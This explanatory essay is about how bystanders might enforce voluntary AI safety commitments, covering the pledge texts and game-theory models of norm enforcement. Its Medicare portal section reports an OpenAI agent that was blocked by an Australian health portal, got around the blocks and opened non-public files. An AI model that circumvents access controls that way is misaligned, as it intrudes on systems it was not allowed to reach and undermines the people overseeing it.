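# Third-party enforcement of voluntary AI safety commitments

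## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and who is a third party to a breach?

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers of large AI models agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their systems before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

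A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the developer to make. A developer here is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and, as a last resort, hold back a system they cannot make safe. Most of these promises carry no penalty, so a developer that breaks one will face consequences only if somebody decides to impose them. Because a broken safety promise often has no obvious victim, a bystander may have to do so. Enforcement by bystanders is called third-party enforcement.

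### The promises

Seven companies initially made the first joint set of commitments, in July 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them.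 For each significant new public release, they promised a report on the model's safety tests, limits and effects on society. The other two commitments are to prioritise research on social risks and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These commitments differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a promised report, but it is hard to imagine what failing to "prioritize research" would look like.

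Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. All of them said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

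The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first signatories, which again numbered sixteen but came from more countries. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

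The Seoul signatories promised more than the White House group had. Each would publish a safety framework, a developer's own policy on which model abilities call for which tests and safeguards, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it took measures to reduce them. It must also describe those measures and what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no measure keeps the risk below the threshold, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government announcement. Signatories also agreed to report publicly on how they implement these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld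 information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, defined in the text as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. A home government may therefore know of a breach that no other state can see.

The frameworks themselves are another layer of promises. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company can rewrite its framework later and sets its own thresholds, although the Seoul signatories agreed that they should set thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments as appropriate. Under the Seoul text, signatories must also explain what part outsiders play in judging whether they follow their frameworks, so a developer that ignores its own policy has arguably broken two promises, one to itself and the public and one to the governments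 that announced the commitments.

The most recent joint commitment is also the shortest, with one page of text and one of signatures. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The Tribune quoted its four points in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company will run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and making sure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". It will have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and set up a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The document sets no penalty and, as Infosecurity Magazine's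 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but criticizes the document for leaving unclear when, and with what tools, the government may step in.

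### Breach, lateness, narrow reading and revision

When people say a company "broke its promise," they can mean at least four different things, and a bystander who wants to respond fairly needs to know which one happened.

A breach is conduct that falls short of a commitment while the commitment is in force. For example, a signatory of the 2023 text would be in breach if it released a model stronger than anything else on the market and never published a report on its safety tests. The text covers such models, and its signatories specifically promised to publish those reports.

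Late performance means that the company does what it promised, but after it was due. The British complaint of April 2024 may be an example, since "yet to provide" implies that the companies could still give access later. How much a delay matters depends on the purpose of the deadline. A safety framework published three months after the French summit is still useful, but it is too late to do pre-release testing once a model is on sale. If any of the three companies released a new model in the meantime without giving the institute access, being late was equivalent to a breach for that model.

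Companies can exploit vague wording by reading it narrowly, as the scope clause of the 2023 text shows. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and the clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and some others as examples of models then on the market. Suppose a company releases a cheap model in 2025 that is better than GPT-4 but weaker than the best model of the day. The company must publish a report if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the date of release. The list of named models favours the first reading, but the second is not absurd, and a company that adopts it can skip the report and sincerely deny any breach. The second reading would also mean that a developer whose models were always second best never had to publish a report. The hacking clause of 2026 is similarly vague. After an intrusion,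 a critic will say that the controls were plainly not robust, and the company can answer that it promised to have robust controls and that robust controls sometimes fail.

A revision is a change to or withdrawal of a commitment by the party that made it. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to revise: their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they tell the public and give reasons. For example, a developer's framework might forbid the release of any model that scores above a threshold on a test of pathogen design. If the developer raises the threshold, publishes its reasons and then releases a model that scores above the old one, it has revised its commitment. If it releases the model first and rewrites the policy a week later, it has breached the commitment, and the new wording does not undo the breach. If it quietly edits the policy before the release, it has complied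 with the amended framework but broken the Seoul promise to announce such changes.

The right to revise covers the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text, including the fourth, which contains the pledge not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. An announced revision can remove as much protection for the public as a breach would. The argument for treating the two differently is that a company that announces a change has been candid, and if outsiders punish it as harshly as they would a secret violation, it has a reason to be less candid next time. The argument against is that a promise does little to constrain a company that can cancel it at will without penalty.

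### First, second and third parties

The first party to a breach is the developer that committed it. The second party is anyone the breach directly harms. A third party is any other actor. A sanction is any penalty that somebody imposes on the developer in response to the breach, from mild ones such as public criticism to severe ones such as a fine or a lost contract.

It is more useful to define the second party as whoever the breach harms than as the person to whom the developer made the promise, which is how lawyers usually define it for contracts. The developers made most of these promises to the public, so under the contract definition every citizen would be a second party and there would be almost no third parties left to study. In the British case, the government was itself harmed when its institute did not get the promised access, so anything it did in response would have been second-party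 enforcement. If South Korea had objected on Britain's behalf, it would have been a third party.

Harm is still an unreliable test of who is a third party to a broken safety commitment, because who has been harmed can change long after the breach. In the case of the missing report, nobody has had data stolen, lost money or fallen ill. The breach therefore has no second party, and if bystanders do not respond then nobody will. But if a proper report would have revealed that the model gives real help to people trying to make a virus, and somebody then uses that help to start a pandemic, the omission has contributed to harming nearly everyone, and few third parties remain.

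Until a breach causes a particular loss, its only effect is a somewhat higher risk for everybody. If exposure to that risk counts as direct harm, nobody is a third party. It seems better to reserve the second-party label for those who suffer a particular loss, to their own systems, data, money or health, and to treat everyone who merely shares in the general risk as a third party. The drawback is that third parties then include many actors with something at stake, so a government that punishes a foreign developer may be protecting its own population from the next accident as much as upholding a norm. Rival developers are even harder to classify, because a company that pays for careful testing may lose sales to one that skips it.

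### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how this distinction applies in practice. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that works through many-step tasks on its own) was researching medical spending with access to the internet. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked the agent, but it "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

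The company was slow to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline shown in documents released to parliament. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Part of the delay was on Australia's side. Australian staff noticed the email a day and a half after it was sent, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

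Albanese expressed his government's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the late notice, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government began a forensic investigation and a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* directed the review to consider, among other things, whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, as Lexie White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and its agencies will consider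 a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

None of this is third-party enforcement, because the agent broke into an Australian government server and Australia was the injured party, even though its ministers called the injury minor. If Canada or Japan, whose own systems were unaffected, had protested to OpenAI or dropped it as a supplier over the same incident, that would have been a third-party sanction. The same applies to the United States, OpenAI's home government.

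It is also hard to say which voluntary commitment OpenAI had broken. The promise about models that hack came three months after the intrusion. The 2023 signatories had undertaken to "work toward" sharing information about risks and to engage with governments "as appropriate", which sets no deadline for telling a foreign government that an agent has been inside its server. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Medicare incident therefore has a victim but may not have breached a commitment, unlike the missing safety report, which was a breach without an identifiable victim.

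Even the Australian government, an injured party, imposed little on OpenAI. Albanese's public criticism was a light sanction in the sense used here. The planned law is not, because it will bind OpenAI's competitors too and applies to future conduct. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and observers did not expect OpenAI to face consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Bystanders have less of a grievance than Australia had, though some have considerable means to impose sanctions. The table lists the main potential enforcers, assuming the breach has not directly harmed them.

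| Possible third party | Sanctions open to it |
|---|---|
| Home government | Summon executives, withhold public contracts, fine or restrict the developer where the law allows |
| Other governments | Protest publicly, refuse contracts, restrict the product in their own markets |
| Rival developers | Criticise publicly, shut the developer out of joint bodies |
| Customers | Cancel, move to a competitor, demand safety terms in the next contract |
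| Investors | Sell their shares, refuse new money, vote against directors |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, refuse cover |
| Evaluators (outside bodies that test models) | Publish an adverse finding, decline further work |
| Campaigners | Publicise the breach, organise boycotts, file complaints with regulators |
| Employees | Object internally, speak out, resign |

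## How can punishment by bystanders uphold a norm, and why do bystanders decline to punish?

Most of the potential enforcers in the table could punish a developer for breaking a promise, but they may not, because the punisher bears the burden while others get most of the benefit.

### The bystander's decision

Suppose a company has broken a safety promise and a bystander is deciding whether to respond. Responding costs the bystander some amount k, which might be a lost contract or a quarrel with an ally. It raises the chance that breaches stop by an amount q, and the bystander gains b if they do stop. Punishing may also bring side benefits r, such as a reputation for being principled. Finally, others may penalise bystanders who stay silent, and m is the penalty that a silent bystander should expect. A bystander who weighs only these consequences will punish if

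qb + r + m > k

This condition easily fails. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 bystanders and each would gain 10 if breaches stopped. A bystander who punishes once loses 5 and raises the chance of stopping breaches by 0.1. Nobody earns a reputation by punishing or suffers for staying silent, so r and m are both 0. Punishing is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to each bystander and 20 to the group, four times the punisher's loss. But the punisher gains only 1 and loses 5, so nobody punishes.

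The bystanders could share the burden of punishing, in which case each would give up 0.25 and gain 1. But each would gain more by leaving the burden to the other 19. Game theorists call it second-order free riding when someone keeps to a norm but leaves the burden of punishing violators to others. It is harder to spot than ordinary free riding because a second-order free rider has broken no promise and may sincerely disapprove of those who do.

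A bystander with a large enough stake will punish alone. If one of the 20 stood to gain 60 instead of 10, punishing would be worth 6 to it, more than the 5 it would pay. A less costly sanction could also work, but a mild public statement that costs the speaker almost nothing may have almost no effect on the company.

The example assumes that every act of punishment adds the same 0.1, which is often wrong. Suppose instead that sanctions are certain to stop the breaches if at least five bystanders impose them, and otherwise achieve nothing. A bystander that expects exactly four others to act should join, because it would give up 5 and gain 10. A bystander that expects only two others to act, or as many as ten, should stay out, because its own sanction would not change the outcome. A bystander may therefore stay silent because it doubts that enough others will join, in which case a credible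 assurance from the others would do more good than a penalty for silence.

Bystanders also have to be fairly sure that a breach took place. Punishing a company that kept its word does nothing to stop breaches, so a bystander who sees only a 50% chance that the company broke its promise, rather than revised it or read it narrowly, should halve q.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a computer simulation of this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation and set out its rules in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

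Twenty players take turns choosing whether to defect. A player who defects gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each other player has a probability S of seeing the defection. The program draws S at random between 0 and 1 for each opportunity to defect, and the player knows its value before choosing. Anyone who sees a defection may punish it. With each punishment, the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2.

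Two traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine how a player behaves. Boldness is the player's willingness to take risks, and the player defects whenever its boldness is greater than S. Vengefulness is the probability that the player punishes a defection it has seen. At the start, the program randomly assigns each trait one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

A player with a boldness of 4/7, or about 0.57, defects when it gets an opportunity with S = 0.3, and gains 3. On average, 5.7 of the other players see it defect. If each of them has a vengefulness of 3/7, between two and three will punish on average, and the defector can expect to lose about 22, far more than it gained.

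Punishing puts a player at a disadvantage. In a population where everybody is as bold as possible, a fully vengeful player will see about half of the 19 defections in each round and lose 19 points by punishing them. A player who never punishes loses none of these points and benefits just as much from any restraint that punishment produces.

Such differences matter because the players evolve. After four rounds, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves in the next generation, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations keep some variety in the population. One can read the copying as people imitating whoever is doing well.

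Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three quite different ways, but he concluded that over time the population would mostly be very bold and hardly vengeful, meaning that the norm had collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo had far more computing power and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed. Their mathematical analysis found only one stable state, in which everybody defects and nobody punishes. A state is stable here if any single player who changed its traits would do worse than the rest.

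The ability to punish is not enough on its own to uphold a norm, even when the defector loses more than four times as much from the punishment as the punisher does.

### Punishing those who stay silent

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Under a metanorm, people may expect bystanders to punish violators, criticise bystanders who do not, or disapprove of excessive punishment. Axelrod modelled the expectation that bystanders punish, with a penalty for those who did not.

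In his second game, a player who sees a defection and doesn't punish it can be punished too. Each of the 18 players other than the defector may notice the failure to punish, with the same probability S that applied to the defection. A player who notices can then punish the one who didn't, and again the target loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. A player's vengefulness is the same for both kinds of punishment, so a player who is quick to punish defectors is equally quick to punish those who let defections pass. In the inequality, m was 0 in the first game and is now large.

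All five of Axelrod's runs ended with the norm firmly in place. He concluded that the metanorm can prevent defection if the population starts out favourably enough.

Galan and Izquierdo obtained the same result for the first 100 generations. When they ran the simulation for a million generations, the norm usually collapsed, regardless of the starting point.

The norm collapses because it deters defection so well. Once players are vengeful, boldness falls to almost nothing, and the few remaining defections happen when S is tiny. S is also the chance that anyone notices a bystander's failure to punish, so a player who sees one of these defections can safely ignore it and save 2 points. Forgiving players therefore score slightly better than vengeful ones, and vengefulness declines. Ignoring defections then becomes even safer, and eventually bold players score better again. Vengefulness can also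 drift down by chance while nobody is defecting, because it has no effect on scores when there is nobody to punish.

The original result also depended on extreme penalties. A player in the second game could gain at most 3 in a round by defecting, but could lose 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish, and the punisher's loss from imposing it, to a tenth of Axelrod's values, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered the smaller values more realistic. People may complain when a colleague comes late to a meeting, but they seldom criticize others for not complaining.

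More surprisingly, the norm survived in almost every run when they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10. A larger temptation leads players to defect at somewhat higher values of S. Others then see more defections and more bystanders who ignore them, so the metanorm stays in use. This suggests that a norm may be easier to enforce if people test it regularly and openly. A developer's promise to publish reports fits that description better than a promise to run internal tests, since few people would know of a skipped test or notice a colleague's silence about it.

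It is unclear how much weight the million-generation result deserves. The model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, and a metanorm that held for 100 generations might be enough. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the short run only shows whether metanorms can delay a collapse, which hardly requires a model. The sensitivity to penalties seems a more serious problem, because it also appears early in the runs.

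The most doubtful assumption is that one trait controls both kinds of punishment. Without that assumption, players who follow the norm but never enforce it would do better than those who punish, and Galan and Izquierdo think it unlikely that the norm could then last. The free-riding problem returns, because each player can leave it to others to punish those who fail to punish. In the example with 20 bystanders, suppose that criticising a silent bystander raises by 0.1 the chance that it punishes the company. The punishment is worth 1 to the critic, so the criticism is worth 0.1, and the critic will bother only if it loses less than that by criticising, which is a fiftieth of what it would lose by punishing the company. The loss can be that small, though probably not if the silent bystander is an important customer or a military ally.

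### When third parties add something to direct retaliation

Many agreements survive without help from bystanders. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can each cooperate for as long as the other does, which is known as direct reciprocity. *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1990) examines what third parties can add to direct reciprocity. The answer depends largely on whether the parties' relationships are alike.

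*Communitarian versus Universalistic Norms* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 2008) calls third-party sanctions superfluous under what the sociologist Émile Durkheim named mechanical solidarity, the cohesion of people who live similar lives. For example, a firm might have ten identical partners and gain 4 now by cheating one of them, but lose 3 later when that partner stops cooperating. Direct retaliation is too weak to deter the firm. If all ten partners agree to cut off anyone who cheats any of them, the penalty for cheating one rises to 30, but the firm no longer has a reason to cheat only one. Its best response is to cheat all ten at once, gaining 40 and losing 30, so the joint threat doesn't deter it either.

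The result changes when relationships are unequal, because stronger partners can protect a weak one by joining in retaliation. Suppose that the firm gains 4 and loses 3 by cheating one weak partner, but gains 3 and loses 4 by cheating any of the nine others. If each partner retaliates only for itself, the firm profits from cheating the weak one. If all ten retaliate whenever any of them is cheated, the firm loses 39 whether it cheats one partner or all of them. It would gain only 4 from cheating the weak partner and 31 from cheating everyone, so neither is profitable.

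When a developer breaks a safety promise, the public is like the weak partner. An ordinary citizen can withdraw very little cooperation from OpenAI or Google, while a government or a large corporate customer can withdraw a lot.

Punishment by bystanders can also uphold a bad norm. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* gives the example of a king and his serfs. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 3. A serf who dealt only with the king would soon stop cooperating, because the king always defects. But if the other serfs stop cooperating with any serf who refuses the king, obeying him can be the better choice. The arrangement is stable if players value the next round at least nine-tenths as much as the present one, and it gives the king a higher payoff than he could get from a one-to-one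 relationship.

Bendor and Swistak (2001) make a stronger claim for third parties in *The Evolution of Norms*. They prove that, for any two-person game of strategic interest, no purely two-party strategy can stabilise behaviour in an evolving population. This is consistent with calling third-party sanctions superfluous in the example with ten identical partners, because that example concerns whether a firm gains by cheating, while the proof concerns whether a way of behaving can resist gradual change in the population around it. In a population where everyone copies their partner's last move, people who cooperate unconditionally do just as well as everyone else. Nothing stops them from becoming common, because in a two-party system no one punishes people for being too lenient with someone else. Once they are common, a defector can exploit them.

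Bendor and Swistak also show that a stable norm can leave everyone worse off than they could have been, although efficient norms are more stable than inefficient ones. Third-party enforcement can therefore keep a rule in place whether or not the rule is good.

### What strangers must know about each other

A bystander can punish only if it knows whom to punish. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) asked how much people need to know to uphold a norm when they constantly change partners, and found an example in which they need to know almost nothing.

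In that example, strangers meet at random, do not recognise one another and see only what their own partners do. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who meets a defector defects against every later partner. One act of cheating therefore spreads like an infection until it reaches the original cheat. If people care enough about the future, this prospect deters them from cheating. Wolitzky's survey of this literature, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), points out that defection spreads exponentially at first, so the threat can work even in quite large groups.

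This is collective punishment, and most of the people it harms have done nothing wrong. It is also fragile. Wolitzky describes a later theorem for the case where each person has a small fixed probability of being someone who always defects. In a large enough population, the average payoff then falls close to what people would get if everybody defected, however patient they are. This is because a rational player who switches to constant defection looks just like one more person of that type, and one more makes little difference to how the rest of a large population behaves. The threat of a collective response therefore cannot deter any individual from defecting.

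Wolitzky concludes that communities need sanctions aimed at particular people, and that these depend on extensive information and communication. Kandori's other main result is that, with such sanctions, a community of strangers can support a wide range of cooperative arrangements if each person carries a label, such as a reputation or group membership, that partners can see.

However, someone has to keep an accurate record of who has cheated, because observers need to know about the earlier offence to judge the response to it. Refusing to cooperate with a known cheat is what the norm requires, but it looks like cheating to anyone who does not know the history. A government that drops a developer after a broken promise has a similar problem if other governments believe it was only protecting its own industry.

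Mistakes make it harder for bystanders to uphold a norm. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that the classic models, including Kandori's, leave out errors, but in reality people misread what others did. The voluntary commitments on AI contain enough vague clauses that two careful readers could give the same company different labels.

Providing information also takes effort, and the people who have it may be afraid to share it. Wolitzky gives the example of eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. In 2006 and 2007, sellers often posted their ratings shortly after the buyer had posted one, especially when both were negative. This looks very much like retaliation, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers in this way, probably for that reason, which made honest complaints less risky.

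An institution can help uphold a norm even if it has no power to punish. The World Trade Organization cannot directly enforce trade agreements, but Maggi argues in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* that such a body can help by verifying violations and informing third parties. Informing third parties matters because, according to *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, "there may be no punishment at all" if a sanction works only once many people have learned of the violation.

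### Do people punish on behalf of strangers?

In the models, bystanders punish only when they gain from it. People are not always so calculating, and experimenters have tested whether they will give up money to punish a wrong done to someone else.

The best-known study of punishment by bystanders is Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). In one game, player A received 100 points and could share them with player B, who had none. Player C received 50 points and watched. C could spend points to punish A, and each point spent took three from A. The players were anonymous, and C had nothing to gain from making A more generous. Almost two-thirds of the players in C's position still punished A for sharing unfairly, and they punished more the less A had shared. In a related game, where C watched two others choose whether to cooperate, up to about 60% punished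 a player who didn't. Players who had lost points to the offender punished much more severely than bystanders did.

There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over to ordinary life. If it did, second-order free riding would be much less of a problem than the models imply. A participant in C's role has just learned of an unfair act, has been given a way to punish it, and has little else to do. Some will guess what the experimenter is looking for, and others may want to appear to care about fairness.

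Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough tried to remove this pressure in *The Unresponsive Avenger* (2018). In five experiments, a stranger insulted the participant, the participant's friend or another stranger. The participant could then retaliate in a task that gave little hint of the study's purpose. People who were insulted became angry and punished, and those who saw a friend insulted did so to a lesser extent. Those who saw a stranger insulted felt some anger but generally did not punish. Participants punished on a stranger's behalf in only one experiment, and they may have done so to avoid other bystanders' disapproval rather than out of a desire for justice. That disapproval would be a penalty for silence, represented by m in the inequality.

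These experiments do not directly refute Fehr and Fischbacher, because an insult is a different offence from an unfair division of money, but they do suggest that the high figures depend heavily on the design. *Norm Enforcement*, by Carpenter and Matthews, reports an experiment with results somewhere in between. Some third parties punished out of indignation and others seemed to act out of reciprocity towards a group, but indignation was perhaps less common than earlier studies had suggested.

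Concern for reputation might explain some of the punishment that does occur. *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (Jordan et al., 2016) proposes that people punish selfishness to show that they are not selfish themselves. As a made-up example, suppose that punishing leaves a trustworthy person worse off by 1 on balance and an untrustworthy person worse off by 4, and that others will offer a punisher a partnership worth 3. Only the trustworthy person gains by punishing, so others are right to trust those who do. This works only if punishing is a smaller net loss for trustworthy people. The paper argues that it would be, because whatever makes honesty worthwhile for some people may also reward them for deterring selfishness.

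In a two-stage experiment, participants could first pay to punish somebody who had behaved selfishly towards another person. A new partner who knew what they had done then decided how much money to entrust to them. Partners trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers did return more of the money. But when participants could also show their character by helping the victim, they punished less, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

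This last finding gives some reason for pessimism about AI commitments. A government that wants to look serious about safety can fund a research institute or host a summit. Either would probably make a better impression than confronting a popular company, and neither punishes the developer that broke its commitment.

Punishers do not always earn a good reputation. In *Cultural Universals and Cultural Differences in Meta-Norms about Peer Punishment*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2017) showed students in eight countries animations in which a character took too much of a shared resource and was punished by either one peer or the whole group. Students in three Western countries and Japan took a relatively negative view of the punishers, while those in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China were more neutral. In the first four countries, r may well be below zero for a lone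 punisher.

The form of the sanction also matters. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people. These were convenience samples of students and others, so they were not representative of their countries. Participants read or watched ten scenarios, such as somebody misusing a common resource or listening to music through headphones at a funeral. They rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and then how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark, gossiping, avoiding the person in future or doing nothing. In all 57 societies, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more acceptable they found confrontation, avoidance and gossip, but countries differed over which of these they preferred. Where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and ostracism, they approved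 more of gossip.

Both surveys asked about individuals, and the public may not judge governments or corporations by the same standards. Still, students in all eight countries considered punishment more appropriate when the entire group carried it out than when one person did. A bystander that waits for others to join before criticising a developer may be free riding, but it may also be right that a sanction from many parties will look more legitimate than the same sanction from one.

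## What does a model of an AI race predict about sanctions for broken pledges?

The models discussed so far are about norms in general. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, applied the same kind of evolutionary game to AI developers who can pledge to work safely and then break the pledge. They found that sanctions for broken pledges make development safer where safety matters most, without holding developers back when the risk is low. However, they assumed that punishers always notice a breach, and that the outside institution always acts and loses nothing by doing so.

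### The race

In the model, two developers race to complete W steps of development, and the first to finish wins a prize B. In each round, a developer either works safely, paying c to advance one step, or works unsafely, advancing s steps at no cost, where s is greater than 1. The developers also split a smaller market income b each round in proportion to their speeds.

The paper's main example sets b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Excluding the prize, a developer earns the following in each round.

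| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | −c + b/2 = 1 | −c + b/(s + 1) = 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Unsafe work earns a higher payoff whether the rival works safely or unsafely, and the prize widens the gap. Each developer works the same way in every round, and if both finish together they split the prize. Unsafe work carries a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. With p_r set to 0.5 for illustration, the average payoffs per round, including the prize, are as follows.

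| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) − c + b/2 = 51 | −c + b/(s + 1) = 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 76.2 | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 38.5 |

Two safe developers split a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round from the prize, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. Market income raises its total to 152.4 per round, but it keeps its earnings only half the time. The safe developer wins no prize and earns 0.6 per round.

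Both developers would earn more if both worked safely (51 each) than if both worked unsafely (38.5 each). But each earns more by working unsafely, whatever the other does.

Whether the developers face this dilemma depends on p_r. Ignoring the small market terms, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Which behaviour spreads is a separate matter. Developers copy whoever is doing well, as in Axelrod's game, and in a large population safe work tends to win out if it earns more than unsafe work against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That happens only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78, and they create three zones:

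- Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads, and two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work spreads although both developers would earn more if both were safe. This is the dilemma zone.
- Above 0.78, safe work spreads without any help.

Near the upper end of the dilemma range, once p_r passes about 0.67, a developer does best to work safely if its rival is certain to do the same. Unsafe work still spreads, because a safe developer gets almost nothing if its rival works unsafely. In that range, a believable assurance from the rival might be enough to get a developer to work safely, whereas at 0.5 the developer would exploit it by working unsafely.

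### Adding a pledge

Before the race, each developer can offer to pledge to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree, and it lowers each one's payoff by ε per round because it limits their choices. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without being punished. The paper considers five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | What it does in the race |
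|---|---|---|
| Punisher (PS) | Yes | Works safely if the rival has also pledged, otherwise unsafely; punishes a rival that breaks the pledge |
| Non-punishing pledger (AS-in) | Yes | Does the same but never punishes, which makes it a second-order free rider |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Always works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | Always works unsafely |
| Safe non-pledger (AS-out) | No | Always works safely |

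In the model, punishment reduces speed. In the main example, it slows a cheat by 1, from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If the cheat's rival does the punishing, the rival slows down too. The rival normally moves at 1, so it still wins the race if it loses 0.3, but if it loses 1 it stops and the cheat wins.

An institution outside the race could instead punish a developer that breaks its pledge, and Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. The honest developer then keeps its full speed of 1 and wins easily. Only the institution is clearly a third party, because the honest developer could lose the race to the one that broke its pledge.

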